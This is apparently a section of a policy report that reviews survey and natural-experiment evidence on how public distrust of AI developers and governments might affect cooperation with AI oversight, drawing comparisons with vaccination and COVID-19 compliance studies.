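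The public relations firm Edelman's much-repeated finding that global trust in AI companies fell from 61% to 53% is out of date. People sometimes cite it as new, but it appears to date from early 2024, and Fudzilla (2024) covered Edelman's findings that March. Even then, Edelman found that people in nine rich countries, including the United States and Britain, rejected the growing use of AI by three to one. In India, Nigeria and Thailand, many more people accepted it than resisted it.

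### Governments as regulators

Putting the government in charge of oversight helps win cooperation from people who distrust developers, but only if those people trust the government more.

The polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025 whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. On average, 54% did, as Stanford HAI reports. Singapore had the highest figure, at 81%, and the United States the lowest, at 31%. This table sets some of the results beside Morning Consult's figures for ChatGPT:

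| Country | Net trust in ChatGPT, April 2026 | Change over a year | Trust own government to regulate AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 72.5 | +9.9 | 65% |
| Brazil | 55.5 | +8.2 | 48% |
| Indonesia | 54.8 | +11.0 | 76% |
| South Korea | 47.1 | +4.9 | 46% |
| Germany | 21.8 | +4.5 | 49% |
| United States | 18.0 | −1.4 | 31% |
| Britain | 11.2 | +4.6 | 39% |
| Australia | 6.7 | −6.5 | 46% |
| Canada | 3.0 | −3.1 | 40% |

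Countries with more trust in ChatGPT also tend to have more trust in their governments on AI. Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation is about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the correlation could come from national habits in answering surveys, such as a tendency to agree with the interviewer's statements. But it suggests that the countries with the least trust in developers often also lack the trust in government that could make up for it.

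In a Pew survey from spring 2025, also covered by Stanford HAI, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. That 44% is higher than the 31% in the Ipsos poll, possibly in part because Ipsos asked about regulating "responsibly" instead. Neither poll suggests that government oversight would do much to raise trust in an unpopular industry.

More recently, pollsters have asked about politicians. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said they trusted neither party to do a good job. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling AI. Even among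 people who identified with a party, only about half thought their own was better on the issue.

Morning Consult's May 2026 survey asked the same people how much they trusted AI companies and governments to use AI responsibly. Net trust was −14 for AI companies, −22 for state and local governments and −28 for the federal government. Using AI differs from regulating it, and someone might fear government surveillance but welcome government safety inspectors. Still, the survey provides no evidence that Americans would readily give a federal agency the information they would keep from OpenAI.

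Many of them want more regulation anyway, as Aghion and colleagues' model predicts. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier.

People outside the United States may also depend on a foreign government's decisions about AI. The American order of June 2026 cut off access to two Anthropic models for customers everywhere. In Pew's survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. A German company that lost access might have accepted the same decision more readily if the European Union had made it.

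National totals don't show how many people distrust both AI developers and the government. If 60% of people distrust developers and 60% distrust the government, the share who distrust both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. If it is 20%, a reporting scheme that let people report to either developers or the government would give 80% of people an option they don't distrust. If it is 60%, the choice would help nobody, and that 60% would need an independent intermediary.

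There is some evidence that distrust of AI companies overlaps with distrust of government in the United States. In Morning Consult's data, average net trust in AI brands was 19.2 among Americans who approved of President Trump and 7.1 among those who disapproved. However, approving of a president is not the same as trusting federal regulators.

### From answers to acts

Polls do not show whether people would help when an oversight measure needed them to. In Baltimore, residents' trust in the police made practically no difference to whether they called them, and people in the AI polls kept using a technology they said they didn't trust. Expressing distrust to an interviewer takes no effort, while reporting an incident takes an evening and giving up ChatGPT might mean more work every day. Distrust may therefore matter less when people have strong reasons to act, and more when the act is risky,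 as when a user has to hand over a passport.

National polls also sample the wrong population for some of the oversight measures. Developers ask users to verify their identity, and frequent users trust AI's information much more than people who never use it. A poll of all adults may therefore overstate distrust among the people asked to verify. It may also overstate distrust among people who could report harm if most witnesses are users, but less so if the harm falls on bystanders, such as a job applicant wrongly rejected by an employer's AI system.

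Audits depend mainly on the hospital managers, insurers and investors who decide whether to act on an auditor's conclusion, and these people tend to earn more than most. In Morning Consult's May survey, adults earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net trust rating of +11, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22. An audit summary might therefore persuade the people who buy AI systems but leave many of the patients and employees affected by those systems unconvinced.

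## Surveys and experiments on who should oversee AI

Surveys show little evidence that distrust of AI developers makes people think oversight is pointless. Distrust has some effect on whom they want to oversee AI, but people who distrust technology companies often distrust the government too.

### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average was above the midpoint in every country.

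They then ran a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and had to pick one from each pair. Three pairs were about the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Three features of each proposal varied at random: whether it aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether it came from government authorities or technology firms, and whether it applied nationally or internationally.

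A single choice is weak evidence of why a person made it. Someone who prefers an international safety rule from technology firms to a national safety rule from the government may care only that the rule is international. But across 128,000 choices, government and company proposals were about equally likely to be national and about equally likely to aim at safety. If people still chose government proposals more often, it must be because those proposals came from the government.

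Respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety than if it aimed at innovation. Since they had to choose one proposal from each pair, they chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. These figures include the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time.

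The preference for government over technology firms was only 2.9 points, about a quarter as large. When a government proposal was paired with one from technology firms, the government's won about 52 or 53 times in 100. An average this small could mean that few people care who writes the rules, or that two large groups have opposite preferences.

On average, people cared more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them. By Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates, a national safety-focused proposal from technology firms would win about 53% of the time, and a national innovation-focused proposal from the government about 44%. The preference for government also changed as people answered more questions. Compared with the first set of questions, it was 4.0 points stronger in the second set and 2.9 points stronger in the last, so it must have been close to zero at the start.

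The results varied a lot between countries. The last two columns of this table are differences in percentage points, and a dagger marks those small enough to be due to chance:

| Country | Average support for regulating AI (1 to 7) | Safety over innovation | Government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.6 | +1.3† | +10.5 |
| Britain | 5.5 | +22.2 | +5.2 |
| United States | 5.4 | +16.8 | +2.8 |
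| Germany | 5.3 | +21.0 | +5.7 |
| Brazil | 5.3 | +9.3 | −2.6 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | +14.2 | −3.0† |
| India | 4.8 | +3.0† | +1.6† |

Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people look for alternatives to the state where it is less able to govern complex technology. But Brazilians may simply think well of the companies. In the polls on trust, they trusted ChatGPT more than Americans did, and they also had more trust in their own government to regulate AI. Their preference for companies also appeared only in the questions about the workplace. Across all seven countries, people had no clear preference between government and companies for overseeing workplace AI, but they preferred government for overseeing AI in policing and warfare.

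Chinese respondents had by far the strongest preference for government authority. They may really want the state in charge, or they may not feel free to tell a survey company otherwise.

### Distrust of companies and distrust of government

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people how much confidence they had in technology companies. The answers were almost uncorrelated with support for regulation (0.04). When the researchers controlled for age, education, perceived risk and other factors, confidence in the companies still did not significantly predict how strongly people supported regulation. In another version of the analysis, which counted only whether people agreed that AI needs regulation, those with high confidence in the companies were slightly more likely to agree.

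Distrust of technology companies neither reduced support for regulation nor increased it, as Aghion and colleagues' model would predict. Fear of the technology mattered much more. People who saw AI as mainly a risk scored 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who saw it as mainly an opportunity.

Distrust seemed to affect whom people wanted in charge. People who trusted technology companies less had a stronger preference for government authority, while those who trusted them more preferred it only slightly. This is what we would expect if distrust moves support from one overseer to another. But the evidence is weak, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance and made several others like it, any of which could have shown a pattern by chance.

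Distrust of government had the opposite effect, since people with less confidence in their government had a weaker preference for government authority. People who distrusted technology companies were also more likely than average to distrust the government. The correlation between trust in the two was 0.44, the strongest between any two attitudes that Lundgren and Tallberg compared. Every proposal in the experiment came from either the government or technology firms, so people who distrusted both had no good choice.

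Support for government oversight of AI doesn't always come from distrust of companies. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for government over companies was 8.6 points stronger among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of the three. Yet in Morning Consult's American poll, high earners were the ones who trusted AI companies. A hospital manager may think OpenAI is honest and still expect the government to regulate it, just as they expect the government to regulate drug companies.

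The experiment was about who develops regulation, so it can't show whom people would believe about an audit. Someone might want the government to write safety rules but prefer an independent laboratory to check whether a model meets them.

### Whom Americans trust to run advanced AI

Americans are much more certain that someone should oversee the most capable AI than about who should control it. Sargent and colleagues surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organisation RAND. They asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee AI systems that rival or exceed human abilities. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10.

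They then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an institution, more than half chose one of the two partnerships.

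Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as meaning that people had no opinion or preferred not to answer, since the list had no "don't know" option. But it could also mean that people distrusted every institution listed. The difference matters for policy because people without an opinion might come to trust a new regulator that did its job well, while people who distrust every institution might not believe what the regulator told them.

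The researchers also ran a regression comparing people who chose each option with people who chose "none of the above", holding age, sex, income and answers to other questions constant. Some of the results fit their interpretation. People who cared less about American leadership in AI were more likely to choose "none of the above" over any other option, as we would expect if many of the people who chose it weren't very interested in AI.

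But people who answered "none of the above" still seemed to care about monitoring. They tended to care more about it than people who chose private firms, about as much as people who chose a public-private partnership, and less than people who chose the US government or a multinational partnership. Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring went with about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", and 27% lower odds of choosing "no oversight necessary" over it. Someone who wants AI monitored but distrusts every institution on the list could easily give these answers. They might not care much about American leadership either, if they distrust the American companies that would provide it.

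The regression can't separate the two explanations, and both are probably true of some people. Others may have wanted an option that wasn't listed. The question about monitoring gave a non-profit organisation as an example of a responsible overseer, but the list of institutions included neither non-profits nor independent experts, so anyone who preferred one of these could only answer "none of the above". A follow-up question asking people why they chose that answer would have helped distinguish these reasons.

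The words "manage and operate" also limit how far the result applies to audits, because an auditor would only examine a system such as Claude, and Anthropic would still operate it. Someone might trust nobody to run an AI system more capable than any human but still believe an auditor who reported that the system was unsafe.

### Slowing down

Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety* gives the results of an online survey of 1,000 US adults on 18 August 2026. Just Capital studies what the public expects of large companies. Of the respondents, 72% supported pausing or slowing AI development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully, and 55% said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models.

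People who used AI every day were even more supportive. Among them, 78% backed a pause or slowdown and 72% said it would increase their trust. They were also more worried about the downsides, with 46% saying that more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem if development paused, compared with 33% of all respondents.

Respondents agreed much less about who should monitor AI safety. The largest share, 23%, chose a federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. Another 18% chose an industry coalition of AI technology leaders, 13% an international board of industry experts, and 11% an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress, while 20% weren't sure. Just Capital attributes the 23% to daily users, but it also says that 29% of daily users chose the industry coalition, so the 23% is almost certainly the figure for all respondents.

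The FDA-like agency came first partly because people who wanted industry involvement had to divide their votes among three bodies made up of industry figures, which together got 42%. This suggests that many Americans want people who understand AI to oversee it, even if those people come from the industry. It doesn't show a preference for self-regulation, because Congress would oversee one of the three bodies and respondents may have thought of the experts on another as independent.

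Just Capital did not select its respondents at random, so it can't calculate a margin of error. It adjusted the results to match the population on some characteristics, but people who take online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and income. Daily users and everyone else differed by only six points in their support for a slowdown, which could easily be chance in a survey of this size. The overall support for a slowdown is more certain, because other surveys have found it too.

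### Independent experts and regulators

People agree much more on who should oversee AI when pollsters offer independent experts as an option and let them choose more than one answer. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a 2025 Gallup survey that asked who should test the safety of AI systems before release. Seventy-two percent said independent experts, 48% said the government and 37% said the companies themselves. These figures add up to 157%, so many people must have chosen more than one.

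Gallup also asked who should make the rules for AI companies. Fifty-four percent of respondents wanted the government to make them and 53% wanted the companies to agree on a shared set, but only 16% thought each company should be allowed to make its own. Americans seem much more comfortable with companies helping to regulate the industry than with a company regulating itself.

Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has asked similar questions. In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) and again in Fathom's *AI Governance*, which covers a survey of 2,036 people from early 2026, independent experts came first:

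| Survey of Americans | Role | Independent experts | Technology companies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Test AI systems before release | 72% | 37% (each company) | 48% |
| Fathom, August–September 2025 | Govern AI | 56% | 50% | 35% (federal government) |
| Fathom, January–February 2026 | Govern AI | 71% | 61% | 51% (federal agencies) |

In Fathom's surveys, people trusted technology companies more than the federal government, but in Gallup's, more people wanted the government to do the testing than wanted each company to do it. Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents preferred the government by less than three points. Americans therefore don't clearly favour either one, and which they prefer in a given survey may depend on how the pollster describes the two.

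In Fathom's surveys, trust in all three kinds of overseer rose by 11 to 16 points in about five months. A real change of that size is unlikely, because Morning Consult found that net trust in AI brands fell for much of the same period. Different wording or a different sample is a more likely explanation. For example, the 2026 survey asked separately about federal agencies and elected officials, and 37% trusted elected officials, close to the 2025 figure for the federal government.

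Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, but it advocates a larger role for outside experts in AI oversight, so the result supports its position. Gallup's similar finding makes the result more credible. A bigger problem is that people can imagine whichever independent expert they like, while a real auditor is a specific person or organization that may be paid by the developer it audits.

British surveys also show strong support for independent regulation of AI. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes a late-2025 poll of 1,928 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute where Parker is an associate director. Eighty-nine percent said it was important to regulate AI independently, and 82% supported mandatory safety testing. Fifty-one percent did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 84% were concerned that the government would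 put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

Many British people therefore seem to want AI regulation but distrust both the companies and the government. An independent regulator would let them have regulation without relying on either. Only 1% said that independent regulation was not at all important, but because almost everyone agreed, the question doesn't show how much people would give up for it.

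In an earlier survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). National Technology's *72% of UK public say new laws would 'boost comfort' with AI* adds that over 75% wanted the government or independent regulators, rather than private companies alone, to oversee AI safety. Because this figure combines support for the government and for independent regulators, it is less useful for choosing between them.

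### Rules for companies and costs for users

Most of these questions ask people to support a rule whose immediate burden falls on companies. Most people would barely notice that burden in their own lives. In Gallup's survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Fathom found that 87% thought it important to hold companies accountable for harm even if this exposed them to liability, and 86% wanted AI companies' claims or products verified even if this slowed innovation. In the late 2025 British poll, 89% agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until proved safe, even if this slows things down.

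Support for a policy falls when it requires giving up something people care about more. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that in Fathom's 2026 survey, support for international cooperation on AI dropped from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. Although 90% rated child safety as very important, people were split between requiring child safety checks before a product launches and allowing a faster launch with monitoring afterwards.

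None of the studies above involved a personal sacrifice comparable to handing over a passport or losing a tool needed for work. The polls are still good evidence that a law making developers submit to audits or report incidents would be popular, because it would burden most voters very little. They are weaker evidence for identity verification and emergency shutdown, which burden users directly, because people can support both in principle without having thought about how they would be affected.

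In the British poll, 89% wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use of AI tools found to cause harm. Anthropic's customers were not certain that Fable 5 was harmful when they lost it in June 2026, so the poll result is a poor guide to how people would react to a shutdown like that. Support for slowing AI development is an even poorer guide, because a slowdown delays new models without taking away the ones people already use.

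Researchers could measure this gap with another conjoint experiment, showing AI users proposals that differ in whether users must upload a passport, whether the developer or an independent body holds it, and how long users might lose a service in an emergency. The results would show how much each personal burden reduces support and whether having an independent body hold the passport restores any of it.

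## Trust and compliance in public health

People have to give something up to comply with public health measures, but they didn't have to do so to answer the surveys on AI oversight. A mask is uncomfortable to wear all day, and parents who vaccinate a child have to trust a stranger about what is in the vaccine. Studies of these measures are therefore better evidence of whether people cooperate less with authorities they distrust. The studies suggest that people often do, but that the effect depends heavily on whom they distrust.

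### Precautions against COVID-19

For *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance* (2022), Badman, Wang and colleagues surveyed 3,369 people in twelve countries and territories, including the United States, Germany, Japan and China, in late 2020. They asked how often people wore masks and kept their distance when health experts would advise it, and measured ten kinds of trust, from trust in national public health institutions to trust in strangers. People who trusted national or local public health institutions more said they complied more. Trust in national political leaders made no significant difference.

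If the same is true of AI, young Americans' distrust of Sam Altman may not matter much. Their opinion of the organisation that receives their reports or checks their passports could matter more.

The effects of trust were modest. For example, people whose trust in national health institutions was 2.2 points higher on a ten-point scale thought precautions cut their risk of infection by only 4.8 percentage points more. Distrust of strangers went with more compliance, perhaps because people saw strangers as a source of infection.

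Badman and colleagues also asked whether governments had explained their decisions, sought feedback from the public and admitted uncertainty. In their statistical model, this openness was associated with more compliance only where it was also associated with more trust. Otherwise it was associated with no change in compliance or slightly less. A government that published its reasons for shutting down an AI model might therefore not persuade people who doubted its honesty. But the researchers assumed that openness leads to trust, and people who already trust a government may be more likely to call it open.

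Thailand contained its first wave of COVID-19 even though many people there distrusted the government. *Public Trust and Policy Compliance during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Saechang, Yu and Li, 2021) surveyed 809 people in February and March 2020. Only 21% trusted the central government and 16% their local government, but 70% to 80% trusted health workers. About 60% said they always took the four precautions health authorities recommended, including wearing a mask and cleaning their hands.

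Respondents with more trust in the government took precautions more often. But when Saechang and colleagues compared people with the same level of trust in health workers, the coefficient for trust in government fell from 0.133 to 0.015, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They conclude that trust in government affected compliance through trust in health workers. But trust in government may have had no effect of its own, and people who trusted doctors may simply have tended to trust officials too. In either case, many people took precautions without trusting the government. Respondents who worried more also took more precautions, just as fear of crime was associated with more calls to the police in Baltimore.

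Saechang and colleagues found their respondents through personal contacts and social media, and most had a college degree, so the percentages may not hold for Thailand as a whole.

In Israel, according to Ayalon (2021), in *Trust and Compliance with COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors during the Pandemic*, the prime minister and the health minister had both broken restrictions that they had introduced themselves. Ayalon surveyed 376 Israelis during a strict lockdown in October 2020. They rated their trust in seven sources, including the government, science and their own doctor, and a statistical procedure then sorted them into groups with similar answers:

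| Group | Number of people | Trust in the government | Trust in science and their own doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted the government only | 178 | Low | High |
| Generally distrustful | 108 | Low | Low |
| Generally trusting | 79 | High | High |

The first two groups had about the same low trust in the government, yet the generally distrustful group took fewer precautions. Distrust of the government can't explain that difference. Age might, because the generally distrustful people were younger and COVID-19 was less dangerous for the young. The survey counted avoiding restaurants and large gatherings as precautions, but a lockdown restricts both anyway, so the answers mix voluntary and enforced compliance.

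The distinction between these groups matters for AI oversight. When Sargent and colleagues asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, many chose "none of the above". These people might still cooperate with someone who wasn't on the list if they resemble the largest Israeli group, but finding a suitable intermediary will be much harder if they resemble the generally distrustful group.

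### The limits of correlation

Some surveys find very large differences in compliance between trusting and distrustful people. *COVID-19 and the Importance of Institutional Trust to Public Health* (Kricorian and Kricorian, 2021) analysed a US survey from early 2021 that asked people whether they trusted the federal government, their state government, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and national health officials to provide accurate information about COVID-19. The least trusting third were over five times more likely to refuse the vaccine than the most trusting third.

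But the least trusting third were also more likely to be white, male, rural and politically conservative. A man might distrust federal officials because of his politics and refuse the vaccine because all his friends refused it. If so, restoring his trust in the officials would not get him vaccinated. Reluctance to comply could also cause distrust, as when someone who hates wearing a mask decides that the officials who recommend it must be lying.

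Surveys also rely on people to describe their own behaviour honestly, and some claim to wear a mask more often than they do. If people who trust the authorities are more embarrassed to admit breaking the rules, they will exaggerate more, and trust will seem to have a larger effect than it has.

Comparing infection rates avoids this problem. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) compared them across 177 countries. Countries where people had more trust in the government and in each other had fewer infections. Where vaccines were widely available, these countries also had higher vaccination rates. The researchers estimated that, if trust caused the difference, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have cut global infections by about 13%. Doing the same for trust between people might have cut them by about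 40%.

The larger figure fits Levi's argument that people are more willing to do their share when they expect others to do theirs. Despite an apparent conflict, it can also be consistent with the finding by Badman and colleagues that people who distrusted strangers were more careful. Someone who distrusts strangers may take more precautions than their neighbours, while a country full of such people may find it harder to organise a common response. Countries also differ in many ways besides trust. Those with less corruption also had fewer infections, and honest government could both earn trust and control disease.

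Natural experiments avoid much of this problem. If an event damages trust more in some places than in others, researchers can check whether cooperation then falls more where trust was damaged more.

### The CIA's sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In early 2011, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted DNA from the children living there to confirm this, so it recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign as cover. The doctor hired health workers who did not know the real purpose. In July, two months after American forces killed bin Laden, *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. In response, the Pakistani Taliban accused vaccinators of spying for the CIA and spread the rumour that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

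*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) measured the effect on vaccination. It compared children born after the news broke with children whose parents had probably already decided about vaccines by then. It then compared this difference across districts with different levels of support for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. Many of the coalition's voters sympathised with the Taliban, so parents in its strongholds were more likely to hear and believe the anti-vaccine messages.

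This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose vaccination fell by 2 points in districts with little Islamist support and by 12 points in districts with a lot. The estimated effect would be the 10-point difference, because a cause that affected the whole country equally, such as a national vaccine shortage, would have lowered both figures by the same amount. The method assumes that vaccination would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both kinds of district. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no sign that their vaccination rates had been diverging before July 2011.

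They used a household survey covering 18,795 young children, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's vaccination card. The table shows how much more vaccination fell in districts where support for the Islamist parties was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between a district and the average:

| First dose of vaccine | Children with a recorded dose | Change per standard deviation of Islamist support | As a share of the recorded rate |
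|---|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42.0% | −5.8 points | −14% |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45.3% | −5.4 points | −12% |
| Measles | 27.8% | −5.4 points | −19% |

The gap was much larger between districts with high and low Islamist support. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39% in districts at the 90th percentile of support relative to those at the 10th.

Official records of the number and size of polio vaccination drives showed no sign that vaccinators had stopped visiting hostile districts, which could have caused the fall without much loss of trust. The results were almost the same after the researchers took the drives into account. The Taliban's campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, the month when the last children in the sample were born.

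The vaccination cards are weaker evidence. Only 3.6% of parents said that their child had not had the polio vaccine, yet interviewers could confirm a dose for only 42% of children. Some parents may have lied or misremembered. Others may have correctly reported drops given on the doorstep, which the study counted only if they were on the card. Some of the measured fall in vaccination could therefore be a fall in doses recorded rather than doses given. However, polio also became more common in the affected districts, with about 0.8 extra cases per district per year for each standard deviation of Islamist support. This nearly doubled the average, so at least part of the fall in vaccination was probably real.

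Parents also began to avoid their own country's health workers, even for services that had nothing to do with the CIA's ruse. The CIA had used a hepatitis B vaccine, but parents turned down vaccines for polio, measles and other diseases. In districts with more Islamist support, they became less likely to take a sick child to a formal doctor and more likely to consult spiritualists, homeopaths or chemists. They also used traditional birth attendants more often.

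The ruse probably did so much damage because the Taliban exploited it. Vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people used or trusted mainstream media, although these media had covered the story widely. Polio vaccination also fell more for girls (7.3 points) than for boys (4.5 points), which makes sense if parents believed the sterilisation rumour, since it was often about girls. The news about the CIA gave people good reason to think that a vaccinator might be a spy, but no reason to think that vaccines cause infertility. Even so, it seems to have made the Taliban's false claim more believable.

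The effect weakened for children born after mid-2012. Around that time, vaccinators started working with religious leaders who supported vaccination, and they carried religious rulings and videos to show hesitant parents. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest this may explain the recovery, but did not test it.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began recruiting about 600 Black men in Alabama, about two-thirds of whom had syphilis, for a study of how the disease develops without treatment. The Service offered the men medical examinations, hot meals and money for burial, and most of them believed they were receiving treatment. The study continued for forty years, long after an effective treatment became available, and ended only when someone leaked it to the press in 1972.

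Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) investigated in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* whether the news kept other Black men away from doctors. They reasoned that older Black men would identify most with the victims, especially if they lived near Tuskegee. They therefore compared how Black men's use of health care changed after 1972 with how it changed for white men or Black women, and tested whether the gap grew more near Tuskegee than far from it.

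After the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, older Black men closer to Tuskegee became more distrustful of medicine, saw doctors less and died earlier. Alsan and Wanamaker estimate that the life expectancy of 45-year-old Black men fell by up to 1.5 years, or about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. Before the disclosure, the share of Black men aged 45 to 74 who had contact with a medical professional in the past year had risen from 54% in 1963–64 to 64% in 1967–68. Death rates for older Black and white men were converging until the early 1970s, when they began to move apart. The same did not happen among women.

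Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reanalysed the evidence and rejected these conclusions. Kaestner accepts it is plausible that the Tuskegee study made Black people distrust doctors, but argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and have no credible evidence that the study's disclosure raised Black men's mortality.

Any comparison based on distance from Tuskegee also compares the Deep South with the rest of the country. The region was changing quickly, and its hospitals had desegregated only a few years earlier. If something else worsened the health of older Black men there in the 1970s, it could look like an effect of the news. Alsan and Wanamaker got similar results for mortality when they allowed for trends in the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, but they couldn't allow for every other regional change.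 The estimate of 1.5 years is therefore too uncertain to rely on, and Pakistan provides better evidence that a scandal can change behaviour.

In a preliminary draft of the Tuskegee paper, Alsan and Wanamaker reported that the disclosure seemed to affect Black veterans and Black women less. They had expected this because many in both groups had already seen doctors in the army or during maternity care, and they thought good experiences would make the news less convincing. If this is right, people who have used a service for years without trouble may be harder to frighten away. But women might have been less affected because the Tuskegee study recruited only men.

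### Forced treatment in Central Africa

Between 1921 and 1956, French colonial governments in Central Africa sent medical teams from village to village to fight sleeping sickness. The teams forced people to undergo examinations and injections of drugs that had severe, sometimes fatal side effects. In *The Legacy of Colonial Medicine in Central Africa*, Lowes and Montero (2021) used the campaigns' records to work out how often the teams visited different parts of five present-day countries.

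In places that the campaigns visited more often, people are now more likely to refuse a blood test in a health survey, and fewer children are vaccinated. Refusing the test is an act, so it is stronger evidence of distrust than telling an interviewer that doctors are untrustworthy. Many of those who refuse were born after the campaigns ended, which suggests that families and communities passed on their distrust.

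Lowes and Montero compare places, so their study has no comparison group like the Pakistani children born before the news. The French had reason to send more teams where sleeping sickness was worse, and those places may already have been poorer or harder to reach. If they still are, that could explain some of the low vaccination, though it less obviously explains why people would refuse a blood test from someone already at their door.

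### What distrust of AI developers might do

In Pakistan, distrust of the CIA spread to people who had no connection to the agency. If distrust of AI developers spreads the same way, a scandal at OpenAI could make people unwilling to send reports to an independent body or to believe an auditor who had never worked for OpenAI. Intermediaries would then be much less useful than they seem. The Thai and Israeli surveys are more encouraging, because many respondents distrusted the government without distrusting doctors.

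How far distrust spreads may depend on what the scandal involves. The CIA misused a vaccination campaign, so people had a specific reason to suspect the next one. If an AI developer collected passport images in the name of safety and secretly used them for another purpose, users would similarly have reason to suspect every other developer's identity checks, even honest ones. A scandal about a chatbot giving bad medical advice would give them much less reason to suspect identity checks, and might even lead more people to report such advice.

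Distrust also varies in how long it lasts. In Pakistan the effect began to fade after about a year, while in Central Africa it seems to have lasted for more than half a century. The colonial campaigns used force against whole villages over decades, whereas the CIA's ruse was brief and took place in one city. Most people have experienced nothing like either from AI developers, and many Americans have no opinion of most developers, so distrust may still be weak enough to change. It could also grow quickly if a developer did something serious enough.

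People may cooperate with a person or organisation close to them when they would not cooperate with a distant authority. In Israel this could have been a family doctor, and in Pakistan perhaps a local religious leader. Possible equivalents for AI include a trade union that collects its members' complaints about an employer's AI system, or a hospital's own safety officer. A national AI auditor would be a professional, like a doctor, but few members of the public would meet one. All this evidence on trusted sources is correlational or anecdotal. Only field experiments, like those on health programmes during Ebola outbreaks, can show whether involving such people increases cooperation.

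### Where the comparison with AI fails

Vaccination programmes need nearly everyone to take part. Only about one in 200 children infected with polio has visible symptoms, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices, which makes even a modest fall in vaccination dangerous. Most AI oversight, by contrast, places duties on a few companies. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents regardless of public trust.

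Even oversight that relies on volunteers may need very few of them. Suppose an AI fault harms 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is over 99.9%, even if distrust cuts each person's chance by a fifth, to 0.8%. If the fault harms only ten people, the same cut reduces the chance of a report from 9.6% to 7.7%. A fall as large as the one in Pakistan would therefore matter little for faults that harm many people but could hide some that harm few. The effect could be larger in practice, because regulators may need several reports before they take a fault seriously, and people in the same community may share reasons for staying silent.

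Health measures also usually protect the person who complies. Parents who vaccinate a child against measles protect that child, so they have a selfish reason to do it even if they dislike the government. Someone who reports a harmful chatbot has often already suffered the harm, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Because they have less to gain, a smaller risk might deter them, such as a small chance that somebody leaks their conversation. Reporting a vaccine side effect is a closer comparison, because it also mostly benefits other people.

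People in the health studies had to cooperate with the institution they distrusted or with others who seemed connected to it. Distrust of an AI developer can instead be a reason to report it or to want it audited, as long as people believe the body handling the reports or audits is independent.

An emergency shutdown of an AI model resembles a lockdown in that people lose something at short notice because of a danger they can't easily check. But a lockdown works only if millions of people keep obeying it, while a developer can switch off a model without its users' cooperation.

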